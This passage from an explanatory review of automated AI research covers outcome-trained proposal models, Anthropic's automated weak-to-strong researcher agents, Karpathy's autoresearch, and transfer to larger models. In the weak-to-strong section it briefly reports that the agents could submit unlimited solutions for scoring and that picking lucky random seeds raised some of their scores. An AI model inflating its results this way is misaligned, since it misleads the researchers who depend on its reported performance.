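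The team then ran four proposals from each version of the model in 60 new situations, drawn from seven tasks that differed from the training tasks in model size or amount of data. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Training step | Real experiments so far | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 131 | 10.9 |
| 64 | 169 | 18.0 |
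| 96 | 200 | 17.1 |
| 128 | 236 | 19.4 |

GPT-6 Sol's proposals averaged 6.5 without records and 6.2 with 300 records in the prompt. Training improved the best proposals as well as the average, unlike in Si and colleagues' run. The best of four gained 23.4 at step 96, up from 11.4 before training. Results were similar for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right.

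Fine-tuning the same starting model to imitate the 300 recorded proposals lowered its average gain to −12.2, and using only the 114 successful ones lowered it to −23.0. A few hundred outcomes were apparently too few for imitation to work, although they were enough to help a predictor that already had a lot of knowledge about the field.

Most of the trained model's average gain came from its proposals for Qwen3 models, which cover only 12 of the 60 situations but account for about 79% of the total gain. Those proposals gained 67.6 on average. In the other 48 situations, the trained model averaged 4.4 and the best alternative 3.1. On NanoChat, a well-tuned recipe, its proposals made results slightly worse. The trained model may mostly have learned which standard improvements a weak recipe lacks. That skill is useful, and it carried over to Qwen3 even when Lin and colleagues left that family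 out of training, with an average gain of 53.7 against 21.6 for the best alternative.

New outcomes mattered because training changes what the model proposes. With the original 100 records, the predictor's accuracy in ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, worse than guessing. With updated records, it stayed between 61% and 69%. The two training runs led to different proposals, which could explain part of this difference, so Lin and colleagues also scored the same proposals with both sets of records. At step 96, accuracy was 46% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

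For example, the original records did not cover one harmful change to NanoChat's batch size, and the predictor forecast a clear gain from it. Without updates, the share of NanoChat proposals that used the change grew from about 30% to 79%. In the main run, the first update included seven tests of the change, which made the model worse in five of them. The predictor then began to penalize the change, and the share of proposals using it fell to 8%.

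Executing randomly chosen proposals gave a lower average gain than executing highly rated ones, 10.8 compared with 17.1. Random testing is meant to find underrated ideas, so this result does not undercut the case for it. Testing highly rated proposals catches the overrated ones that training is about to reinforce. With so few records, a single unrepresentative outcome can also mislead the predictor, as happened in the random version. A replacement for local attention improved its training task by 1.4%, and the predictor began to reward similar changes, which turned out to be harmful on the new tasks.

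Data collection and predictions cost about $40,000, and training added $16,000. The trial is good evidence that 200 well-chosen outcomes can improve a model's proposals for small training runs. But the largest test model had 486 million parameters, and no human experts proposed changes for comparison. The model making the proposals also chose from a defined set of recipe settings, although it could combine them freely and suggest some new variants.

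### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

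If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. The researchers were adapting known methods, however, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. Picking lucky random seeds also raised some of the agents' scores.

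To test whether the agents' ideas transferred to other data, the team retuned the settings of two of them for new datasets without changing the methods. The best idea worked on both mathematics and code, while the second worked only on mathematics. The second idea relied on answers the strong model gave without training, which were much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one successful idea, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method depends on the strong model clearly preferring one of two answers before training, and on the production data its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they asked for the preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only a one-token choice between A and B, which is plausible but untested.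 One failed transfer is also too little evidence to estimate how often such ideas fail at larger scale.

This was a search in which the agents' parameters never changed. It shows how much a capable model can achieve on one problem when experiments are quick (each training run took under two hours), but not whether outcomes improve a model's judgment on its next problem. Wen and colleagues suggest that such work may need diversity more than research taste. Agents assigned different directions improved faster and ended higher than agents left to choose, most of which converged on a few approaches such as self-training. They converged without any reinforcement learning, so the repetition in Si and colleagues' experiment probably came partly from the model's existing tendencies. Diversity is a poorer substitute for judgment when each experiment takes thousands of GPU-hours.

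### Autoresearch and transfer to larger models

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a program called autoresearch to let a coding agent improve the training of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger but still fairly small model train 11% faster (Fortune, 2026). According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and the changes cut the time for a 24-layer model to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

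Later systems use the results more effectively. *Rehearse* (2026) tests this on a similar task, with 100 experiments per search and five searches per method. Proposing one idea at a time improved the score by 7.1% on average. Proposing several ideas and running the first improved it by 6.9%, and having a model predict which to run improved it by 8.4%. Adding a store of earlier outcomes raised the gain to 10.7%, with an advantage on all five seeds. The model's parameters stay fixed here too, but unlike most of the other trials, this one separates the benefit of remembering outcomes from that of having more ideas.

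*Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports a larger difference on the original five-minute task. Karpathy's loop stopped improving at about 0.977 bits per byte after roughly 255 runs, while a search guided by a predictive model reached 0.934. Each result comes from a single search, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap of 0.042, because the three full AutoScientists searches on a similar task ended within 0.002 of each other.

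These searches mostly refine and combine known methods. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) found nothing in its agents' work as structurally new as the Transformer. Prime Intellect found that its agents were good at tuning and at combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. A judge trained on outcomes from such searches would learn a lot about refinements and very little about new architectures.

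Transfer to larger models is also less dependable than Karpathy's result might suggest. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent moved from a 5.8-million-parameter image classifier with ten classes to a 22-million-parameter one with 100 classes. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the first setting and raised it by 0.77 in the second. The agent carried its old settings over and rechecked them only after a person told it to. The reversal is not purely an effect of scale, because the number of classes also changed. Still, a record that left out the model size and dataset would have misled a judge in the same way.

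Karpathy's test at 24 layers measured all 20 changes together. The 11% could come from 20 small gains, or from two large ones and 18 changes that do nothing. Removing each change in turn from the larger model would take 20 more runs of about two hours each, plus repeats to measure the noise. This would give a judge a separate outcome at the larger size for each of the 20 changes, but none for the roughly 680 rejected changes.
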